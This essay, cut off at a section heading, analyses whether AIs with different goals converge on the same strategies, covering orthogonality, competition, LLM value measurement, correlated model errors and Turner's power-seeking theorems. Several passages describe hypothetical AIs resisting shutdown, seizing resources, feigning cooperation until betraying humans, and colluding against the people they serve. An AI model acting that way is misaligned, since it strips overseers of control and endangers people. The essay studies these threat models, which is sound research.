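# Whether AIs with different goals behave differently, given shared strategies and competition

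## The question and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as gathering resources and staying in operation. Companies and governments are building AI systems for different purposes. If the thesis is right, these systems may act alike despite their different goals, and a fault in one could be a fault in all of them. A separate argument is that competition removes AIs that act differently, whatever their goals. A more hopeful view is that many unlike AIs would keep one another in balance.

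### Two AIs with unrelated goals

Two AIs, each far more capable than any person, could have different goals. One might aim to make as many paperclips as possible, and the other to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the first example. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might use up the Earth to build supercomputers. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites both examples and develops a mathematical model of such agents.

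Suppose each AI starts in a single data center. The paperclip AI can't make many clips there. It needs steel, factories and power, and before any of that it needs computers to plan with. The Riemann AI needs computers to search for a proof and power to run them. So at first, both acquire computers and energy. Later, the paperclip AI uses its power to make wire and run presses, while the Riemann AI uses its power to check lemmas.

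An AI's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, here the clips or the proof. The computers and the energy are instrumental goals, because the AI wants them only to help it reach its final goal. A strategy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may meet. These two strategies lead to the same action whenever computers are scarce and to different actions whenever they are plentiful.

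Behavioral diversity is how much agents differ in what they do in the same situations, so the answer depends on which situations are observed. A judge who watched only the first month would think the two AIs were copies, while one who watched only the last month would never guess that they had once bid for the same power stations. Testing both AIs in the kind of situation the judge left out would reveal either mistake.

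### Why people expect varied goals

The expectation that AIs will vary draws on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A search for good plans can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach.

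Bostrom gives more than one reply to the objection that a clever enough mind would work out what is worth wanting and come to want it. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an AI could keep improving its beliefs without changing its desires. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, an AI could be very good at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Bostrom does admit that the thesis has limits. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

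The thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent AI a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Getting from "AIs could have any goals" to "AIs will have different goals" takes a further premise about how people build them. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, supplies that premise by arguing that current methods can produce AIs with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can hardly predict or shape.

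This is a claim about engineering, and it could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true. Bostrom says an AI's goals might be predictable if its designers succeed in giving it the goal they intended, or if it inherits its motives from a human template, as a faithful emulation of a brain would. If most builders intend similar goals or start from similar material, their AIs could end up alike even though many other goals were possible.

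### Why different goals may call for the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, an early statement of instrumental convergence, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He predicted that such systems would model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, and act more and more like the rational agents of economics. They would also protect their goals from alteration and themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use those resources efficiently.

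His usual example is a chess robot, though the reasoning doesn't depend on chess. In a talk on the paper, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that a robot can't play chess once somebody turns it off, so a robot that cares only about chess will act to prevent this. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, which gives it a motive to rob banks.

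Bostrom put the thesis more cautiously. He wrote that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He named five categories of such goals.

| Instrumental goal | Why it serves most final goals | The paperclip AI and the Riemann AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal | If either AI disappears, perhaps nobody finishes its work |
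| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | An agent that loses its present goal will stop working toward it | A Riemann AI that comes to want paperclips proves nothing |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Better factory plans; a better search for proofs |
| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more out of the same inputs | Cheaper wire; faster chips |
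| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power can go into almost any project | Steel and electricity; processors and electricity |

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to file. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the similar example of airline passengers, who all bought tickets without needing to value tickets for their own sake. The distinction matters for predicting behavior, because an AI that cooperates with people to serve its goal has a reason to continue only while cooperation serves that goal. Bostrom describes an AI that calculates the decimals of pi and behaves well until it expects to get more decimals by turning on humans.

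How much the strategies have in common depends on how broadly one describes them. A test proposed on Arbital divides all possible strategies into those that include some kind of action, such as gathering resources, and those that don't. If the best strategies for the vast majority of goals fall on the same side (the entry uses 90% as an arbitrary threshold), then that kind of action is convergent. "Acquire resources" may well pass, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably won't, since some other method is likely to work better. Two AIs can therefore fall in the same class and still do visibly different things, such as buying power stations or building solar farms. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing a far stronger chess program, where you can predict with great confidence who will win but can't predict the program's next move.

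A larger qualification applies when there are many AIs. Bostrom's most dramatic case, endless expansion into space, concerns a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He grants that an agent competing with others of similar power may gain too little from expanding to justify it, or may arrive after its rivals have taken everything within reach. He writes that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates the instrumental reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. So the argument is clearest for one AI acting alone, whereas someone relying on variety among AIs has many in mind.

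Critics also disagree about which behavior the AIs would converge on. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the AI researcher Mark Waser held in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals too, and that intelligent systems must therefore become ethical. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own model, an agent trades only while it gains more by trading than it would by taking the resources through force or other means. Waser is far more optimistic than Omohundro, but he too expects AIs with different goals to act alike.

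### What competition adds

So far each AI has reached its strategy by its own reasoning, but in his 2008 talk Omohundro also described an outside pressure. Rivals can exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences to take its money, and competing species similarly exploit one another's mistakes. Over time, both processes favor agents that make fewer mistakes. This pressure would affect even an AI that had never thought about instrumental goals.

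Selection is a change in the make-up of a population because some kinds of agent are kept or copied more than others. The usual statement of its conditions comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three:

- **Variation.** The members of the population differ from one another.
- **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents in the respects that matter.
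- **Differing success.** Some kinds survive or reproduce at a higher rate than others.

The conditions for natural selection do not require genes. Lewontin stressed that they apply to any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. They also do not require competition for a scarce resource. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat will still undergo selection if one divides faster.

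In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith imagines such a case, with two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two. If type A splits every day and type B every second day, A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by √2, or about 1.41. Starting with one of each, the population after ten days has 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B. A's share has risen from half to 97% without any A harming a B.

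He also discusses culling, in which some individuals die, others live and none reproduce. He is inclined to call this only part of evolution by natural selection. Culling is relevant to AI because a company that withdraws one model and keeps another changes the mix of models without copying any. Whether real AI systems meet all three conditions is disputed.

Suppose that customers rent both the paperclip AI and the Riemann AI as office assistants, and that the owners make more copies of whichever earns more. If the Riemann AI neglects the filing to think about prime numbers, it loses customers and its share shrinks. If it does the filing exactly as well as the paperclip AI, in order to stay in service until it can gain access to more computers, the two earn the same and selection doesn't change the mix of goals. Because competition acts on what agents do, it can make a population behave uniformly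 while its final goals stay as varied as before. Someone who judged the AIs only by their office work would miss this variety.

Selection doesn't always end in uniformity. Lewontin thought it common, perhaps even the rule, for an individual's success to depend on the makeup of the population around it. In one such case, which biologists call frequency dependence, a strategy's success depends on how many others use it. When rare types do better than common ones, a mixture can last.

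### Many powers or one

For AIs to balance one another, they must be able to resist one another as well as differ. A multipolar world is one with several AIs or AI-backed powers, none of which can dictate to the rest. Its opposite is a singleton. Bostrom (2005) introduced the term in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so might a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart.

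The number of goals is not a reliable guide to the number of powers. A singleton can contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Ten paperclip AIs in ten countries might look like a multipolar world, but on Bostrom's definition, agents who all accept the same values can together form a singleton.

Bostrom also describes how rivals limit one another's failures. A state that adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its neighbors, lose people to them or be invaded, and it may eventually copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton has no rivals to put this pressure on it. But several powers can also fail together, for instance in an arms race that none can stop alone. And a balance of power among AIs may do little for anyone outside it. A note on the If Anyone Builds It site considers a coalition of superintelligences that have already agreed to divide the available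 resources and would not want to divide them again with newcomers.

### Three questions, and the order in which to take them

The original question therefore splits into three. Do AIs with different goals each reason their way to the same means? Does competition remove the AIs that act differently? Do the remaining AIs check one another?

An answer to one of these doesn't settle the others. The paperclip AI and the Riemann AI might choose identical means and be enemies for that very reason, because they want the same electricity. Two AIs that behave quite differently might still find it worth their while to work together against the people they serve. Anyone who has to decide how far to rely on variety should take the checks in this order:

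1. Find out whether the AIs' final goals differ, and find out separately whether their behavior differs in the same situations.
2. Work out which strategies those goals have in common, and at what level of description.
3. Check that the argument fits these particular goals and circumstances. An AI that gains nothing from more resources, or has no way to get them, may fall outside it.
4. Compare the prediction with what current AI models do in tests.
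5. Estimate which behaviors competition would remove and which it would keep, and then whether selection acts on real AI systems strongly enough to matter.
6. Ask whether the AIs that remain would have reason to oppose one another or to cooperate, and who would bear the cost.
7. Ask whether one of them could outgrow the rest, since a balance lasts only as long as the others can resist.

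## Measuring whether goals differ and whether behavior differs

How diverse a group of AIs looks depends on which situations a judge observes, as with the paperclip AI and the Riemann AI. It also depends on which AIs the judge counts and how finely the judge describes their behavior. Suppose a bank uses ten AI assistants from five developers. They look varied compared with ten copies of one assistant, but much the same compared with a group that includes a chess engine and an autopilot. If the judge records only "refused", an assistant that politely declined a request counts the same as one that declined and called the police.

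The level of description is the easiest of these to overlook. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) uses programming contest entries from 2019 to mid-2026 to separate the wording of programs from their approach to a problem. He argues that programs can become more alike in wording without becoming more alike in their ideas. Comparing only the text could therefore show a loss of diversity that comparing the methods would not.

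### A measure in bits

A standard way to connect goals with behavior is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. For a final goal G and an action B, the formula is

I(G;B) = H(B) − H(B|G)

If you pick an AI at random from the population and watch it in the chosen situation, H(B), the entropy of the behavior, is your uncertainty about what it will do before you know its goal. H(B) is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all possible actions, where p is the probability of each action. One certain action gives 0 bits, two equally likely actions give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. H(B|G) is the average uncertainty that remains once you know the goal. The difference, I(G;B) = H(B) − H(B|G), is how much knowing the goal reduces your uncertainty about the action, on average.

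A larger example adds two AIs to the paperclip AI and the Riemann AI. One has the goal of mapping the stars, and the other has the goal of growing the largest possible pumpkin. All four goals are equally likely.

| What the four AIs do | H(B) | H(B) once the goal is known | I(G;B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gather resources | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Each builds its own thing: a wire press, a proof checker, a telescope, a greenhouse | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |
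| The same, but the judge writes down only "builds something" | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Each picks one of the four projects at random, whatever its goal | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |

The second and third rows describe the same events and differ only in their label. In the last row, the population's behavior varies as much as possible, but the variation is unrelated to goals. A judge who watched the gathering and building stages equally often would get 1 bit, which is wrong for both stages, so it is better to report each situation separately.

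If the judge watches each AI only once, random choices can look like the second row. Running each AI again can reveal the randomness, as when the pumpkin AI builds a greenhouse on Monday and a telescope on Tuesday. A result of 0 bits doesn't by itself prove instrumental convergence, where different goals call for the same means. Mutual information can never exceed H(G), the variety in the goals themselves. If all four AIs wanted paperclips, the result would be 0 whatever they did, so the judge also needs separate evidence that the goals differ.

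### How researchers infer a model's goals

The goals were given in the example. Nobody can look up the final goal of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, or be sure that it has one. Researchers have to infer its goals from what it says it values, how it chooses between outcomes, or what it does in use.

The easiest method is to ask a model about its goals, but models have learned how people like to hear values described. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which often reflect ideals or what sounds respectable, and revealed preferences, which appear when a choice means giving something up. The two can differ widely. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models filled in a standard questionnaire about human values and also chose what to do in 3,000 realistic dilemmas. On a scale where 1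 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the questionnaire answers correlated with the choices at only 0.32 on average. The 47 people in the study showed a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.41.

Choices between outcomes give a fuller picture. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, and each model had to answer "A" or "B". From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Their statistical model gives outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that the AI will prefer x to y with probability

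P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap much larger than the noise gives nearly 100%. If a model's answers were haphazard, no set of values would predict them well. For larger models the predictions were increasingly accurate, and the largest ones had circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled.

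This method can reveal preferences that a model would not state. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny having such a ranking if asked directly. But forcing an answer can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that an A-or-B question doesn't distinguish between a strong preference, indifference and uncertainty. When models could give a neutral answer in concrete scenarios, many consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between their stated and revealed rankings fell to around zero or below. A judge can check for this by offering a neutral option and seeing whether the ranking still holds.

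Even a genuine preference may not be a final goal. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 short stories in which a starting state led to a good or bad ending with some probability, such as 70% from one start and 20% from another. Larger models tended to value a starting state according to the ending it made likely. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. Models apparently prefer some things as a means to others, so a list of a model's preferences will mix instrumental goals with final ones.

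How an AI behaves in use is closest to what the judge cares about, but it is the weakest guide to the AI's final goals. Different goals can produce the same behavior, as with the two office assistants that did identical filing. Behavior also doesn't always match the preferences that the other methods measure. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest a little over 60% of the time.

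### Whether today's models have different goals

Most broad comparisons find that models' values differ little. Mazeika and colleagues compared every pair of models and found that more capable models assigned more similar values to the same outcomes. They suspect overlapping training text is the cause but did not test this. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that most leading models resemble the same human value profile, which is at a socially approved extreme, far from the average person's. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the value-based decisions of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher.

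*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for disagreement among AI models. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favoring it) and scored the answers.

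Out of 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 produced wide divergence across most models. Claude models prioritized ethical responsibility, Gemini models prioritized emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok prioritized efficiency.

These results are more compatible than they seem. *Knowing But Not Doing* summarizes a model's values on ten broad dimensions, and two models can have nearly identical totals while disagreeing about many individual cases. Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote cases in which good values clash, so their proportions are a poor guide to how often models disagree in ordinary use. They also relied on one model's scoring. Current models seem to share broad values but rank them differently when they can't satisfy them all. This difference might matter a great deal to someone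 choosing between Claude and Gemini, but it is far smaller than the difference between an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants a mathematical proof.

Zhang and colleagues also found disagreement where the intended goals were the same. OpenAI publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave and trains all of them to follow it. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, five OpenAI models still disagreed strongly on 26,295 scenarios. The disagreements often pointed to a fault in the specification. All five models broke it 9.7% of the time where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. H(B|G) is therefore well above zero. Some of the variety among today's models comes from gaps and contradictions in their instructions, and a better-written specification could remove it.

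### Likeness that comes from shared training

Models may also act alike for reasons unrelated to their goals. Developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods, so a judge who sees several models do the same thing could easily mistake the effects of similar training for instrumental convergence.

The best-known evidence is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They scored similarity with embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Most of the models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

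How much of this similarity is excessive depends on how similar the answers should have been. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, though they note that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison from answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. For example, a river metaphor and a thief metaphor score as fairly similar because both are short, poetic sentences about time. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the 0.8 threshold that the original study had treated as convergence. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the effect was smaller against this baseline but still present. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer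 models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually repetitive.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a simpler test that doesn't require embeddings. It asked 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as trees, tools and flowers, and then to pick any word. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 tests, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked for any word, the models said "serendipity" 46% of the time. The top answer's average share was 63%, compared with the 12% expected if models chose words in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, so the models weren't simply repeating common words. Their answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories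 with human data.

These habits seem to start early in training, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and before developers teach it to follow instructions. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, took a small model that had completed only this first stage and taught it the format of a metaphor, without using time as a subject or a river as an image. It still mostly compared time to a river. Adding a single example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model began using the sandwich comparison only after five to seven repetitions. If that holds for larger models, two developers with different aims could start with similar text and end up with models that have the same habits.

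### Shared mistakes

Wrong answers are especially informative because a model seldom has anything to gain from getting an exam question wrong, so a shared goal is an unlikely explanation when two models choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. In one collection of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. In another, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

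The practical effect can be large. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none.

Part of this agreement could come from the questions, since unrelated models will choose the same wrong option if it is very tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same two collections of tests and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so the adjustment can hide real similarity. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the shared mistakes made the questions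 look hard and the models seem independent. The similarity reappeared when they added models from other developers. Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to test as varied a set of models as they can, decide in advance which kinds of agreement count as normal, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers one way to set the baseline, by measuring how often the remaining models choose the same wrong option.

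Several follow-ups in 2026 still found shared errors:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while earlier research puts the usual figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models to grade other models' answers. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. Leading models paired with open ones scored only 0.07. The experiment doesn't identify the cause.
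- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed together on 3.3% of a mixed set of 480 questions. Their pairwise correlations predicted 0.11%. A gap remained when the researchers kept only one model per developer.

If N estimates have errors that correlate at r, they carry about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models estimating rough quantities. At that correlation, estimates from thirty models carry about as much information as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59), or 1.66, independent estimates.

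### Telling shared training from converging goals

Instrumental convergence predicts that AIs with different goals will act alike only when the action helps them achieve those goals. Answering "oak" rather than "elm" doesn't help with any ordinary goal, so agreement on trees must come from something else. A judge can therefore use trivial questions like Parikh's to estimate how much a set of models has in common before any strategy is involved, but can't use them to tell whether a particular worrying behavior has the same source.

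To test whether the goal affects behavior, the judge can change the goal and keep the model. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to name something, such as a letter or a city, under different rewards. When rewarded for matching another copy of the same model, the copies agreed 72% of the time, against 31% for pairs of people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, against 3.5% for people. The drop from 72% to 27% is a response to the goal. The remaining agreement seems to come from habit and some difficulty choosing at random, since the models did better when told to list many answers and pick one by chance. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

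The same method can test an instrumental goal such as gathering resources. Researchers could ask two models, trained as differently as possible, to prove a hard theorem, a task where more computers would help. They could then ask both models to summarize one page and stop, which extra computers wouldn't help with.

| What the judge sees | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| Both models gather computers for the theorem and neither does for the summary | The computers are useful for that goal |
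| Both gather computers for either task | A habit the models share |
| One gathers computers for either task and the other for neither | Something in the first model's own training |

The first row is less conclusive than it looks. Human writing is full of people who gather resources when they need them, and a model could be imitating them without reasoning about what it needs. An unfamiliar setting helps test for this, such as a made-up game in which blue tiles do the job that computers usually do. A model that collects blue tiles only when they are useful probably isn't copying a habit. Also, a prompt gives the model a temporary goal but doesn't remove whatever final goals it acquired in training. The same caution applies to tests of whether models resist shutdown.

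The cause of the similarity matters because different causes need different remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues made answers more varied just by rewording the request, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Training on different text might do more. But if AIs behave alike because resources are useful for many goals, neither change would remove the similarity, since any AI that planned well for its goal would find the same means.

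## Working out which strategies different goals have in common

Whether a goal favors staying in operation or gathering resources depends on what the AI could do afterwards. To find the strategies that many goals share, someone can list the outcomes still reachable after each action and count the goals whose best outcome is among them. In small cases this takes only simple arithmetic.

### One end state against three

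Suppose an AI has to choose between "stop" and "go on". If it stops, its operators switch it off for good. If it goes on, it picks one of three projects: making paperclips, proving the Riemann hypothesis or mapping the stars. It can end in one of four states. A final goal here is a list of four numbers, one for how much the AI values each end state. The judge doesn't know the goal and so draws each number independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

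Going on is better unless "off" has the highest value of the four end states. Each is equally likely to have the highest value, so going on is best for 3/4 of goals.

The same numbers determine the AI's power, which is how well it can do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. After stopping, the AI gets the value of "off", which averages 1/2. After going on, it gets the highest of three values. The probability that all three are below x is x³, so the highest averages ∫₀¹ (1 − x³) dx = 3/4.

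The next choice looks quite different. Among the goals that favored going on, a third are best served by paperclips, a third by the proof and a third by the star map. Goals that agreed on the first step part ways on the second. This becomes more pronounced as the number of projects grows. Each AI's choice here follows from its goal, so the mutual information between goal and action is simply the entropy of the action:

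| Projects available after "go on" | Goals for which going on is best | First choice (stop or go on) | Second choice (which project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 3 | 75% | 0.81 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 91% | 0.44 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 0.08 bits | 6.64 bits |

Adding projects makes the AIs more uniform in whether they accept being switched off and more varied in which project they choose. A judge who saw a hundred AIs working on dozens of different projects would be right to call them varied in their choice of project, but that variety would also be a reason to expect nearly all of them to refuse to be switched off.

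The answer also depends on how the judge lists the end states. Counting red paperclips and blue paperclips as separate projects raises the share of goals that favor going on from 3/4 to 4/5, which is right only if some of the goals value the two colors differently. The judge has made an error if splitting an outcome changes the result even though none of the goals under consideration distinguishes between the parts.

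### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into general theorems. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. An optimal policy is a strategy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

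They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V\* is the best total the agent can expect from s under the reward function R, and E is the average over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward it gets there. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example above, power is 1/2 after stopping and 3/4 after going on, whatever the discount rate.

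The theorems rely on a kind of symmetry. One set of possible futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger one. For instance, swapping "off" with "paperclips" turns the end state after stopping into one of the end states after going on. If "off" is the best outcome under some goal, swapping the values of "off" and "paperclips" gives a new goal under which paperclips are best, so the new goal favors going on. Each goal that favors stopping has its own partner that favors going on, so the goals that favor stopping can't outnumber those that favor going on.

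"Most goals" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a goal assigns the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the four end states. There are 24 ways to arrange those values. "Off" gets the 0.9 in 6 of them, and one of the projects gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favor an action if, whichever reward function one starts from, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the action as favor the alternative. "Most" can therefore mean as little as half, leaving out ties. It is also a count of possible goals, not a forecast of which goals people will build. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be likelier in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

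Discounting decides which theorem applies. One of them holds at any discount rate, but the futures must match step for step, a condition that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The example doesn't meet it. Stopping leads straight to "off", while going on leads first to a junction where the AI picks a project. In a Markov decision process the junction has a reward of its own, so suppose the judge draws that from 0 to 1 as well. Going on is then best when

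value of "off" < (1 − γ) × value of the junction + γ × value of the best project

Since the value of "off" is uniform, the chance that the AI goes on equals the average of the right-hand side, (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. An AI that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) goes on under half of all goals. The share rises to 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1. AIs with different goals therefore agree more on this first step when they plan further ahead.

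Another theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. For these agents, only the states they could stay in or cycle through forever matter, which makes the symmetry much easier to find. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, whereas a running agent has many places it could end up, so Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. In their example, the video game Pac-Man without its normal scoring, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final situations possible. The theorem doesn't predict the route an agent takes to its final situation.

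An action that leads to more power isn't always the best action for more goals. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which one route leads to a position with three reachable end states, and another goes straight to a position with two of those three. With values drawn uniformly, the first position has a power of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Yet the first route is best for only a third of goals, those that most value the end state the second route can't reach. For the rest, it is a detour. Ranking the routes by power alone would put them in the wrong order, a mistake that can be avoided by also counting the goals each route serves best.

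Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent AIs will seek power. They study optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, and they leave open when one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. Philosophers have also questioned how much such theorems establish. Thorstad raises several objections in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the underlying claim but suspects that it may have little predictive value.

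### Agents that fall short of optimal

No real AI finds the best possible strategy in every situation. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument still applies to imperfect agents if they are retargetable, meaning that somebody could redirect them to other outcomes by changing a setting, such as their goal.

An agent is retargetable from "off" to the projects if the same rearrangement of values turns every setting where it is more likely to choose "off" into one where it is more likely to choose a project. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n settings lead to a project for each one that leads to "off". In the example n is 3, because "off" can trade values with any of the three projects. This explains the count of 18 to 6 above. It also improves on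 the earlier theorems, which guaranteed only that at least as many settings lead to the larger set of options as to the smaller one.

A surprising range of agents qualify. For example, an AI might pick its favorite end state 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the four at random. If its favorite is a project, it goes on with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.925. If its favorite is "off", it goes on with probability 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225. Averaged over all goals, the probability is again 75%. An AI that picked its least favorite end state would also go on for three-quarters of goals, since "off" ranks last for only a quarter of them.

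These AIs all choose among outcomes rather than acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel. A driver with a randomly chosen destination still has to stay on the road. An AI that chose between "stop" and "go on" by tossing a coin would go on only half the time, no matter how many projects it could pursue by going on. An agent that always stops, whatever its goal, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

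The careless AI also shows why a judge shouldn't treat a high rate of going on as evidence that the AIs have reasoned about their goals. An AI that ignored its goal and picked an end state at random would go on 75% of the time too. Changing the goal distinguishes the careless AI from the random one, as it did for the language models rewarded for matching or differing. If "off" were the best outcome, the careless AI would go on 22.5% of the time, while the random one would still go on 75% of the time.

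### Taking resources from places an AI doesn't care about

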